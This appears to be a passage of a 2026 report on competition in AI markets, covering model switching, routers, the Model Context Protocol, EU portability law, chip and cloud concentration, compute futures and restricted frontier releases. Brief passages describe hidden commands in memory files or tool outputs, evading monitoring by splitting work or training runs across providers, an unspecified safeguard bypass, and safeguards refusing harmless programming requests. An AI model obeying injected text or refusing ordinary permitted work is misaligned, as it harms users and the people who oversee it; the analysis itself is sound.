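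That is a mild response for a nominally identical product. In Budish and colleagues' model of stock exchanges, the cheaper of two exchanges with the same share price gets every order. Hosts differ in reliability and in how they handle customers' data, which probably explains some of the loyalty. Part of the response came from OpenRouter's own software, which factors in price when a customer lets it choose the host.

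The estimate doesn't show what happens when one model becomes cheaper than another. *State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, compared models and found that those priced 10 percent lower had only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more usage. This result isn't adjusted for quality. Better models cost more and attract more users, so the comparison understates how much customers care about price.

OpenRouter's customers are also unusual. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) describes them as application developers who want the option to switch models, and predicts that large companies with tested systems will switch more slowly.

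### Who uses which models in 2026

Consumers, businesses and programmers have settled on different leaders.

| Users | What the figure counts | Date | Leading three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumers worldwide | Share of all assistants' monthly users | End of May 2026 | ChatGPT 46.4%, Gemini 27.7%, Claude 10.3% |
| US businesses | Share that paid the developer that month | October 2026 | Anthropic 44.8%, OpenAI 40.6%, SpaceXAI 6.3% |
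| Programmers on OpenRouter | Tokens processed | To 9 September 2026 | Tencent's Hy4 preview 19.7 trillion, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna 12.9 trillion, Z.ai's GLM 5.3 Flash 12.3 trillion |

Sensor Tower figures reported in IT之家's *数据机构：ChatGPT全球市场份额首次跌破50%* (2026) put ChatGPT's global market share below 50 percent for the first time, a milestone also covered in Hale's *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (2026). The drop does not necessarily mean that people stopped using ChatGPT, because the shares match each assistant's monthly users divided by the sum for all assistants, which counts a person who uses two assistants twice. If 100 people use ChatGPT and 50 of them add Gemini, ChatGPT's share falls from 100 to 67 percent although nobody has left. The market was also growing fast, with visits to AI websites up 70 percent in a year to 9.5 billion a month, according to Constantin's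 *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads* (2026).

However, many consumers do leave. Rijo (2026), in *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds*, reports that 45 percent of new users of Claude's website were still using it after six months, up from 25 percent.

The business figures cover more than 85,000 US companies that pay their bills through Ramp, and count any payment to a developer during the month (Benaich 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*). In October, 56.8 percent of the companies paid for an AI product, and the shares paying Anthropic and OpenAI added up to 85.4 percent (Kharazian 2026, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*). At least 28.6 percent must therefore have paid both. Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* reports that 16 percent paid both in January, up from 8 percent a year earlier. About 4 percent of each developer's customers cancelled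 every month, so there was no sign of customers leaving OpenAI for Anthropic in large numbers.

Larger companies behave similarly. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) cites figures showing that Anthropic's share of companies' spending on language models rose from 12 to 40 percent between 2023 and 2025, while OpenAI's fell from 50 to 27 percent. Yet only 11 percent of teams had changed supplier in the past year, and 66 percent had upgraded to a newer model from their existing supplier. Anthropic gained mainly from new spending, much as the Frankfurt exchange gained mainly from newcomers.

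Kharazian estimates that 1 percent of businesses supply 80 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from companies on Ramp. Engineering teams account for 72 percent of the spending he can assign to a department, so OpenAI and Anthropic would lose the most revenue if those teams switched providers.

OpenRouter users have switched models a great deal. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that closed models handled roughly 80 percent of tokens there between May and September 2025, but that by July 2026 closed models from the four leading US developers handled only 23 percent. The number of tokens those developers' models handled still rose. OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026) list eight models from Chinese developers among the ten most used in September. Token counts are a poor guide to revenue, though, since cheap models process a lot of text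 for little money and two of the ten were free. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* found no visible loss of business customers at OpenAI or Anthropic.

### How model routers resemble order routers

A broker's software checks the prices on every exchange and sends each order to the exchange with the best price. A model router similarly sends requests to different AI providers, so customers of either service can use many suppliers without dealing with each separately. The two are most alike for open-weight models, because more than 20 companies host some of them and the router can choose the cheapest or fastest.

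Choosing between different AI models is harder than choosing between stock exchanges. A share is the same on every exchange, so order-routing software only has to compare prices, fees and speed. A model router has to predict which model will give a good enough answer, or pay for an answer and then judge it.

*The Multi-Lab Enterprise* describes FrugalGPT, which sends a request to a cheap model first and moves on to a more expensive one if the answer looks poor. It cut costs by up to 98 percent while matching the best model's quality. RouteLLM uses data on which answers people prefer to learn which requests need the expensive model. It cut costs by 85 percent on one test and 45 percent on another.

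Suppose a router sends each request to a cheap model first and resends it to an expensive one when it detects a failure. The cheap model costs $0.23 per million tokens and the expensive one $1.86, the average prices of open and closed models on OpenRouter in mid-2025. The cheap model fails on 300 of every 1,000 requests, and the router detects 270 of those failures. If all requests are the same length and checking costs nothing, the average price is $0.23 plus 27 percent of $1.86, or about $0.73. The customer saves 61 percent but receives 30 wrong answers that the expensive model, if it never failed, would have got right. Stock order routing can get a customer a worse price, but the share is the same on every exchange.

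Changing models in the middle of a long task also costs money, because developers charge much less for text that their model has recently processed. If an agent has built up 200,000 tokens of notes and the normal price is $3 per million tokens, having a new model read them costs 60 cents, compared with 6 cents for the old model if its discount is 90 percent.

Unlike stockbrokers, routers have no legal duty to find the best result for the customer. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* points out that developers earn more when customers choose expensive models, even for tasks that cheaper ones could do. A developer that runs its own router has the same conflict of interest and little reason to send work to a competitor.

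### A shared protocol for tools

AI agents need access to tools such as calendars, databases and code repositories. If five agents each need their own connection to 40 tools, developers have to write 200 connections. With a common standard, each agent and each tool needs to support the standard only once, which takes 45 implementations.

Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI assistants to tools, in November 2024. A tool's owner runs a small program, called a server, that lists what the tool can do and what information each action requires. The assistant gives this list to its model. When the model outputs a request for an action, the assistant passes the request to the server and returns the result to the model. The same server works with any assistant that supports the protocol.

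No regulator required AI companies to support or share the Model Context Protocol. OpenAI adopted it in March 2025, and Google announced its support the following month. In December 2025 Anthropic handed it to a new foundation within the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after shared software.

Dominant exchanges have usually resisted such links, but OpenAI had little to lose from one because its own marketplace for tools had not caught on. Anthropic was then the smaller company and had the most to gain, like the smaller venue in the example of 100 traders. Tool makers also preferred to write one connection for all AI developers, so a developer that stayed out would have offered its customers fewer tools.

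The protocol is voluntary, so a developer can add private features that work only with its own models, or stop supporting it. The protocol also covers only the connection to tools, and doesn't carry over what an assistant has learned about its user.

### Memory, agents and company workflows

*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* notes that stored conversations and personal settings do not move easily between assistants. Narayanan and Kapur expect switching to be much harder for businesses. They argue that the leading models are so similar that selling their answers is close to selling a commodity, and that developers will try to escape low margins by selling products that are harder to replace.

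Narayanan and Kapur's most striking example of what makes switching hard is the agent that works as a member of staff. Anthropic launched one such agent, Claude Tag, in June 2026. An agent that works with every team picks up knowledge that nobody has written down, and the company may be unable to remove the agent without losing that knowledge. Narayanan and Kapur also describe contracts that commit customers to several years of spending, and assistants that Microsoft and Google bundle with office software. Some users also become emotionally attached to a model. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o and then restored it after users who liked its personality protested.

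The cost of switching AI suppliers grows with the number of tasks a company has automated. Suppose a firm runs 200 automated workflows and needs two days to adapt and test each one with a new model, at $800 a day. Switching would cost $320,000. If the new supplier saved the firm $200,000 a year, it would take about 19 months to recover that cost, and both models would probably be out of date by then.

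This kind of lock-in may not last. Large customers can insist on portability before they sign, and other software companies already hold much of their data. Narayanan and Kapur think that if open standards make the software that coordinates agents easy to replace, more of the profit may go to customers and to the firms that install agents for them. They recommend setting rules on interoperability and portability before switching becomes harder.

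### What EU law requires

Three EU laws already give users some help in leaving, although none was written with AI assistants mainly in mind.

The General Data Protection Regulation lets people obtain the personal data they have provided to a company, in a machine-readable format, and pass it to another company. This should cover the messages users typed and the files they uploaded. It probably doesn't cover everything an assistant has concluded about them, which may be the most useful part of its memory.

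The EU Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, covers businesses as well as individuals. A provider of cloud-based data processing must let a customer leave on no more than two months' notice, normally complete the move within 30 days, and hand over the customer's data. From 12 January 2027, it may not charge for switching. The Act's definition of these services is broad enough to include many AI services sold over the cloud, but the provider can withhold its trade secrets, and the customer does not receive the model's parameters.

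The Digital Markets Act imposes stricter duties on very large platforms the European Commission has designated "gatekeepers". They must give users free and continuous access to their data and let rivals connect to certain features of their operating systems. The Act covers search engines and virtual assistants, among other services, but has no separate category for chatbots. A developer such as OpenAI would come under the law only if the Commission placed its product in an existing category. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google must open Android features to rival AI services and whether chatbot companies may receive its search data.

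These laws help users export their data, but they don't require other AI providers to accept it. An options trader can close a position on any exchange because the exchanges share one clearing house. A user who downloads three years of conversations has no similar assurance that another assistant can use them.

### Safety when users can move

If customers could easily move their workflows between AI models, developers would have a stronger commercial reason to fix faults that harm those customers. For example, if a developer's agents leaked customers' files, a company that could transfer its workflows in a week could credibly threaten to leave. This works only for harms that customers notice and suffer themselves. Customers may never find out that their supplier does little to stop hackers from using its models, and those who do may not care enough to switch.

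Users suspended for abuse could switch just as easily. If a developer suspends an account after repeated requests for help attacking a company's network, the user can download his conversations and continue with another developer, which would see a new customer with no history of abuse. He could also divide the work between two developers so that neither sees anything alarming, much as a manipulator can split trades between exchanges. FINRA can connect such trades, but no regulator can connect an AI user's activity across developers.

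Portable chat histories would probably add little to this risk, because a determined user can start again without them and can already run open-weight models that nobody monitors. Portable agents are more worrying, because an agent may have passwords, access to payments and standing instructions that its owner has tested with only one model. If a company tells its agent never to send money without approval, the old model might obey in 99.9 percent of cases and the new one in 97 percent. Switching models would then raise the number of payments sent without approval from 10 to 300 in every 10,000, even if the company changed nothing else.

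Imported material can be dangerous because models can mistake text they read for instructions. A memory file or the output of a connected tool could contain hidden commands. When assistants support a common protocol, one malicious tool can reach the users of all of them.

Some of these problems have fairly simple remedies. A portability rule could cover data and settings but not permissions, so the new supplier would have to check the user's identity and the owner would have to authorise each password and payment again. The company could also run its own tests before using the new model, which would slow the switch but still be much quicker than rebuilding everything.

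Sharing suspensions between developers is more difficult. Developers could share a list of users they have removed, but the list would expose private information, and if one developer suspended someone by mistake, that person could lose access to the others' models too. A broker that an exchange refuses can appeal to the SEC, but AI users who lose their accounts have no equivalent regulator.

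## Who controls AI chips and cloud computing

AI developers have far fewer suppliers to choose from than their business customers do. Training and running a large model takes thousands of specialised chips. Epoch AI finds that many developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, depend almost entirely on five companies, known as "hyperscalers", for access to these chips: Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle.

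### From the chip factory to the cloud

Nvidia designs most AI chips, which are graphics processing units (GPUs), and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them. TSMC also makes the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only supplier of the machines TSMC uses to print the finest circuits. The hyperscalers and smaller, AI-focused "neoclouds" buy the chips, install them in data centres and rent many of them out by the hour or the year.

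| Stage | Leading suppliers | Latest share | What mainly keeps suppliers few |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines for the most advanced chips | ASML | All | Development cost |
| Making advanced chips | TSMC | Large majority | Factory cost |
| Designing AI chips | Nvidia | More than 80% of high-end AI GPUs | Software written for its chips |
| Owning AI chips | Five hyperscalers | 71% of computing power, end of 2025 | Capital and scarce supply |
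| Renting out cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | 63% of spending, end of 2025 | Scale and the cost of moving |

Nvidia's share comes from *AI Token Futures Market* (2026). The OECD's figure for 2023 was 90 percent. Counting only GPUs leaves out Google's chips, TPUs. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google holds around 25 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022, and TPUs make up about three quarters of Google's share. TPUs are therefore about 19 percent of the total, which leaves at most about 81 percent for Nvidia before counting chips from Amazon, AMD and Huawei.

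The hyperscalers' share of AI chips rose from 63 percent in early 2024 to 71 percent, by Epoch AI's estimate. If Google has 25 percent and the other four share 46, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for chip ownership is between about 1,150 and 1,700, assuming that all the remaining owners are small. That is below both the threshold for a highly concentrated market and the index for US stock exchanges. The index probably understates concentration for a frontier developer, which needs many thousands of connected chips at once and can't assemble them from many small owners.

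The three largest firms took 63 percent of business spending on cloud computing of all kinds in the third quarter of 2025, up from 61 percent two years earlier, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). TechInsights' *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion* puts Amazon at 28 percent in the fourth quarter, Microsoft at 21 and Google at 14. CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*, which also uses Synergy's data, reports 67 percent for the three in the second quarter of 2026. But Amazon lost two points over that year and Google gained two, so Microsoft would have had to gain about four for the total to rise that far, and a different way of counting seems more likely.

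### Why each stage has few suppliers

Economies of scale explain the concentration of chip making fairly well. An advanced factory costs around $20 billion, and TSMC spreads that cost over orders from nearly every chip designer. These designers depend on TSMC as heavily as traders depend on a dominant exchange. But TSMC designs no chips of its own, so it doesn't compete with its customers and has little reason to favour one customer's products over another's.

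Nvidia's position owes more to a network effect around CUDA, the software platform used to program its chips. Programmers write for CUDA because so many tools already exist for it, and tool makers support it because so many programmers use it. A buyer who switches to a rival chip that is equally fast and cheaper still has to rewrite code. Google got around this by writing its own software, and Anthropic uses chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon. Rewriting costs about the same however many chips the buyer uses, so a company that spends billions on chips can afford it, but a laboratory renting 64 usually can't.

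Owning AI chips requires both money and access to supply. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers accounted for about half its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026. Demand has exceeded supply. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the hourly price of renting an Nvidia H100 for a year rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026, although the chip dates from 2022 and faster ones had replaced it. Chips for rent without a long commitment had sold out, and the customers who held them wouldn't give them up.

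New firms can still enter the rental business if they get chips. CoreWeave, a neocloud, went from almost no cloud revenue to $1.5 billion a quarter in the two years to the end of 2025, according to TechInsights. That is only about 1.3 percent of the market.

Epoch AI thinks less than half of AI computing power probably goes to the frontier developers, although their share is growing. Anthropic and OpenAI have been able to grow faster than the world's chip supply because they could take over so much computing power from other uses. Once they use most of it, they can grow only as fast as the chip supply, and whoever allocates new chips will then have much more influence over which developer stays at the frontier.

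### Cloud firms as investors in AI developers

In January 2025 the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission, a competition regulator, published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*. The report covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The cloud firms had invested more than $20 billion in return for equity or shares of revenue, some rights to be consulted or to exclude rivals, and access to sensitive technical and business information. The developers also got discounted computing, but had to spend much of the investment on their partner's cloud.

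The FTC's staff called this last arrangement circular spending, and it gives cloud firms an advantage over other investors. For example, if a cloud firm invests $5 billion in a developer that must spend $4 billion of it on the firm's cloud services, and those services cost $2 billion to provide, the stake costs the firm a net $3 billion. The same stake would cost a pension fund the full $5 billion. The cloud firm can therefore outbid the fund if it has no other customer for that computing capacity. In a shortage, it could sell the capacity to someone else, so much of the advantage disappears.

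The staff warned that the partnerships could make it harder for other developers to obtain computing power, raise the cost of switching clouds, and give cloud firms information that their competitors lack. The study described contracts and didn't measure harm, so it is better evidence of what cloud firms could do than of what they have done.

The partnerships also make developers' accounts hard to compare. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, Anthropic counts everything customers pay for its models on other companies' clouds as revenue, then pays for the computing and gives the cloud firm a share. Before 2026, OpenAI counted only 20 percent of such sales and didn't pay for the computing. If customers had spent $100 on each developer's models this way before 2026, Anthropic would have reported $100 in revenue and OpenAI $20, regardless of profit. A developer may also not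 control the computers that serve these customers, in which case it can't move them to research when sales are slow.

Since the FTC's study, the developers have become less tied to any single cloud provider. In October 2025 Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new computing contracts, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. In April 2026 the two companies agreed that OpenAI could sell its products through any cloud and that Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology would no longer be exclusive. Anthropic agreed in November 2025 to spend $30 billion with Microsoft, which promised to invest up to $5 billion in return. Amazon, Anthropic's early backer, agreed in February 2026 to invest in OpenAI as well.

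Using several cloud providers (multi-homing) reduces the risk that one of them could cut off a developer. But Microsoft and Amazon now have stakes in both of the leading independent developers, and Google competes with Anthropic while supplying and part-owning it. An investor in two rivals gains less when one takes customers from the other, so multi-homing has weakened exclusive ties but raised a new concern about competition. Both developers apparently want to own more of their computers, and Anthropic planned to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026, according to Epoch AI.

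### Trading compute on an exchange

Ownership of AI chips would matter less if anyone could buy an hour of compute on an open market, as they can buy a share or a barrel of oil. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended improving the financial market for compute so that start-ups and academics could access it. Several exchanges have since announced futures on GPU rental prices.

| Venue | Product | Status |
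|---|---|---|
| CME | Futures on H100 and B200 rental prices | Planned for 5 October 2026, awaiting approval on 23 October |
| Intercontinental Exchange (ICE) | GPU rental futures | Announced in May 2026 |
| Nodal | Futures on two generations of Nvidia chips | Seeking approval in November 2026 |
| Architect | GPU rental futures | Seeking approval in November 2026 |
| Kalshi | Yes-or-no contracts on five chips | $4.4 million traded by 27 July 2026 |
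| Polymarket | Yes-or-no contracts on three chips | $285,000 traded by 27 July 2026 |

CME Group (2026) designed each contract to represent a month's rent for one chip. That is 730 hours, according to *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026), and the contracts settle in cash against an index from the data company Silicon Data. Suppose a neocloud rents out 100 H100s and sells 100 contracts at $2.35 an hour. If the index and its own rental price both fall to $1.70, the neocloud gains $47,450 on the futures, which makes up for the lower rent. If the index falls to $1.70 but its own price falls to $1.50, the gain is $14,600 less than the lost rent, a mismatch traders call basis risk.

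The CFTC has been cautious about compute futures. Its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026), published in August, took the preliminary view that compute may not yet be interchangeable, standardised or liquid enough to support them. The request drew more than 100 responses (Srinivasan 2026, *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*). The Information's *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* reported that CME would miss its October date. CME's chairman complained that the regulator was taking a long time over CME's contract when Kalshi already offered something similar (Bautzer 2026, *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*), and later said he hoped for approval "sooner rather than later" (Basar 2026, *CME on Track for Record Year*). Nodal and Architect were still waiting in mid-November (Srinivasan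 2026, *Compute Desk raises $45m to build clearing infrastructure for compute futures*).

Kalshi's contracts are a poor substitute for futures. Roberts (2026), in *Kalshi’s CEO is racing to build a futures market*, describes a contract that pays $1 if renting an H200 chip costs more than $5 an hour on average in August. It pays the same dollar whether the price averages $5.01 or $8, so it gives a buyer little protection against a large rise. The research firm Allium found that two days before a contract closed, its price was typically still about 10 percent away from the outcome. Kalshi's total trading through July equals about five seconds of trading in oil futures, which exceeds $70 billion a day.

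If several exchanges launch, the Bund and FMX episodes suggest that most trading will end up on one of them. Their indexes also differ, so a trader couldn't close a CME position at ICE even if the two shared a clearing house. Darrell Duffie, a finance professor at Stanford, told Roberts he expects the large incumbent exchanges to win because they already have the customers.

### Why one hour of compute is not like another

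Unlike two Accenture shares, two rented H100s may not be interchangeable, because one may do much more work in an hour than the other. Silicon Data found that the performance of rented Nvidia GPUs can vary by as much as 38 percent in practice, according to the news site Transformer. If a slow machine needs 1.38 hours to do what a fast one does in an hour, and the fast one rents for $2 an hour, an hour on the slow one is worth about $1.45.

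Customers' needs vary even more. *Agora* (2025) measured workloads on identical hardware at the same hourly rate and found that their use of a single resource differed by a factor of up to 45. A customer whose job mostly moves data through memory pays the same rent as one whose job mostly multiplies numbers, but the two would value a given chip differently.

Engineers have tried to define a common unit of computing. Silicon Data's index uses the Standardized Compute Unit, which is one H100 running for an hour at a set numerical precision, with fixed conversion rates for other chips. The Chinese company DataCanvas bills customers in units of 312 trillion operations a second for one hour. Conversion rates account for differences between chip models, but not for how the chips are connected. A thousand H100s in one building with fast links can train a large model together much better than the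 same thousand scattered over ten cities, but both groups would measure the same in any of these units.

Compute can't be stored, so nobody can buy it when it is cheap and deliver it when it is expensive. Electricity has the same problem but still trades on exchanges because a grid carries power from any generator to any customer. Moving a training job to another cloud, by contrast, means copying the data, checking the software and finding a free block of connected chips.

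The indexes also have weaknesses. The CFTC understands that secret private contracts carry most of the market's value. Some indexes rely partly on list prices that the cloud companies set themselves. A former trader told Transformer that a provider could list a high price for GPUs and quietly discount storage for the same customer. Suppose a provider supplies a quarter of the prices in an index and lists them 20 cents too high, without selling any chips at a loss. The index rises by 5 cents, and a position of 10,000 contracts gains $365,000. Regulated oil and metal markets have had similar trouble, but their regulators can usually see more of the trades.

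A cash-settled future wouldn't do much to widen access to computing power, even if it worked well as a hedge. A start-up that bought futures before the H100's price rose would have made a profit, but on-demand chips would still have been sold out. The market might help indirectly, since a reliable forward price makes it easier for a neocloud to borrow and build. Compute Desk, which supplies Nodal's index, is raising money for technology to deliver computing time, which would come closer to what the White House intended.

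Futures would also tie AI more closely to the financial system. Rama Cont, a professor of mathematical finance at Oxford, told Transformer that the main danger is the debt behind the data centres, and that a more efficient model could make lenders doubt that debt. Though futures wouldn't cause the losses on it, they could spread them faster, because losing traders must post more margin immediately and may sell other assets to raise it.

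### Neutral access to compute

In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, legal scholars Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) propose regulating the concentrated stages somewhat like railways or telephone networks. A cloud company would have to serve customers without discrimination, so it couldn't give its own AI developer better terms than a rival developer. Structural separation would go further and stop a company from owning businesses at neighbouring stages, such as a cloud and a model developer. They also propose public computing facilities, so that researchers wouldn't have to depend on the large firms.

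Google is a clear target of the proposal because it runs a cloud, designs chips, develops models and holds a stake in Anthropic, one of its rivals. So far, though, it has sold Anthropic very large amounts of computing, perhaps because the revenue and the stake are worth more to it than weakening a competitor. That could change if chips became scarcer or the AI race became closer.

Fair access is much harder to apply to chips than to stock exchanges. An exchange can admit another broker, or sell another copy of its data feed, with almost no effect on existing customers, but while one developer is using a chip, nobody else can use it. If a cloud has 100,000 connected chips and two developers each want 75,000, equal shares give each 50,000, which may be too few for either to train the model it planned. If the cloud instead sells to the highest bidder on published terms, the richer developer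 gets the chips even though the rule is neutral. A first-come rule favours whoever signed a long contract years ago. A regulator would have to choose among these rules, and each would help different developers.

One objection to making cloud firms treat customers equally is that companies will build less if they must share the result. Exchanges made the same argument against Europe's open-access rule for derivatives. It is stronger for chips than it was for old futures contracts, because chips go out of date within a few years and owners have to keep buying. But under such a rule a cloud firm could still charge enough to cover its costs, and would lose only the extra profit from favouring its own developer. Structural separation would reduce investment more, because Google and Amazon have funded much of Anthropic's growth.

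Europe has focused on making it easier to switch cloud providers. The EU Data Act's switching rights cover rented computing as well as AI services. For basic infrastructure, the old provider must also take reasonable steps to help the customer get comparable results on the new one. The Act doesn't prohibit penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early, so a European developer with commitments like Anthropic's $441 billion would still have to pay to leave. The right to switch is also of little use if every other cloud has sold out. The rules help ordinary business customers most, because any large cloud can meet their needs.

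### Chips as a point of control

Neutral access would let more people train powerful models, including some who would train dangerous ones. Concentrated supply makes it easier for governments to stop them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) explains that chips are better for this than data or algorithms because governments can detect large data centres, count chips and withhold them from particular buyers, and have only a few producers to supervise.

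In October 2022, the United States restricted exports to China of chips above certain speeds. Nvidia responded with the H800, whose slower links between chips kept it within the limits. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 of them. In October 2023, the United States tightened the rules to cover the H800. Chinese developers could still rent restricted chips in data centres abroad, because renting a chip didn't count as exporting it. Since 19 November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a US rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

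These rules show that a government can act through a handful of suppliers, but they restrict customers mainly by nationality. Stopping dangerous training runs would also require knowing what customers do with the chips. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud firms verify their foreign customers and report those training large models. Large runs are easier to monitor because they need thousands of connected chips for weeks, so a developer can't easily divide one between clouds. But a developer could save a half-trained model and continue on another cloud. Easier switching between clouds would help developers avoid detection this way, unless cloud firms shared records of large runs.

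The number of customers a rule on training runs would cover depends on the size of the runs it targets. An H100 can do about 990 trillion operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40 percent of that. At that rate, based on Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, Kimi K2.5 would need about 4.1 million H100-hours, or 1,900 chips for 90 days. Renting them at $2.35 per chip-hour would cost roughly $10 million. GPT-5 would need about 21,000 chips for the same period, at a cost of $109 million. A rule that covered only runs of GPT-5's size would have missed Kimi K2.5, whose score was nearly as high. Covering both would bring in many more customers, including universities and ordinary companies.

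Governments also don't always use their control over chips for safety. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in exchange for 25 percent of the revenue. But strict export limits give China a stronger reason to build its own supply chain, which the United States would not control.

Neutral access and control can be partly reconciled. As with brokers on US exchanges, a compute rule could require clouds to serve developers on equal terms if they meet published safety standards for very large runs. Small customers would not need this check. Deciding who sets the standards would be difficult, since a cloud firm with its own AI developer would have a reason to find fault with a rival developer.

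## Restricted releases of the strongest AI models in 2026

Control over chips limits who can train a powerful model. In 2026 AI developers and the US government also began to limit who could use one. In a restricted release, a developer offers a model only to selected users because the model could cause harm. Most of the 2026 restrictions concerned hacking. They raise the question of whom a supplier may turn away and on what grounds, which stock exchanges have faced for decades.

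### From chosen partners to an application form

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to put the model on general sale. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including a 27-year-old one in the OpenBSD operating system. Anthropic gave access to 11 outside partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It did this so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model, and it offered them up to $100 million of free use.

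On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, its cybersecurity programme. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company looked for organisations on which a successful attack could be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also got access.

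OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, introduced in February, verifies users' identities and then relaxes the safeguards for security work. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), the company promised "clear, objective criteria" and said it was neither practical nor appropriate to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves. It planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, but kept GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer requests, for a smaller group.

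| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it at first |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations chosen by Anthropic |
| 14 April | GPT-5.4-Cyber | Security firms and researchers vetted by OpenAI |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 | The general public, with some hacking and biology requests blocked |
| 12 June | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Nobody outside Anthropic, after a US government order |
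| 26 June | GPT-5.6 | About 20 companies, at the government's request |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | Members of OpenAI's Daybreak security programme, with paying customers to follow within days |
| 6 October | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Security teams that pass Anthropic's vetting |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Paying ChatGPT users and software developers |

By the end of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had similar policies. Both sell their strongest general models widely and keep a less restricted version for vetted users. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, describes OpenAI releasing the models to its paying customers on a single day. OpenAI released GPT‑6 Cyber on 5 November and offers it only through Daybreak (OpenAI, *GPT‑6 Cyber*). Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that Mythos 5.2 and the publicly sold Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable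 has extra safeguards. Access disputes are now usually about which safeguards a customer can have removed.

On some work, the safeguards make little difference to ordinary users. On one test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 percent and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 percent. But the safeguards can block harmless requests. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes Claude refusing to help him look for interesting patterns in the settings of a common programming tool. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned GPT-6 Astra's safeguards might stop long tasks unrelated to security.

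### The order, the directive and the request

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the order told the national security agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking ability, and developers could then ask whether an unreleased model met the threshold for review. De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) adds that a group led by the National Security Agency was to design a framework for giving the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. The order states that it authorises no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", as quoted in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have imposed such a system without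 a statute.

Ten days later the government used its existing statutory power to control exports. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a directive barring all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer, three days after Fable 5 went on sale.

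The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it understood the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. The company had reviewed the technique and found that it exposed a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent and fair process set out in law. Since the government published no account of its own, it is hard to judge whether the danger was real. Transformer suspected in *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* that the administration was punishing Anthropic for an earlier dispute over military use of Claude.

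Anthropic restored the models on 1 July, with Mythos 5 going at first only to a set of US organisations.

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that on 25 June two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners, the government's first such request before a launch. OpenAI complied the next day. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI called its arrangement voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had shared the partners' participation with the government. But Quartz (2026) reports a memo in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was approving access one customer at a time. Such a system is in effect a licence, and OpenAI said it should not become the long-term default.

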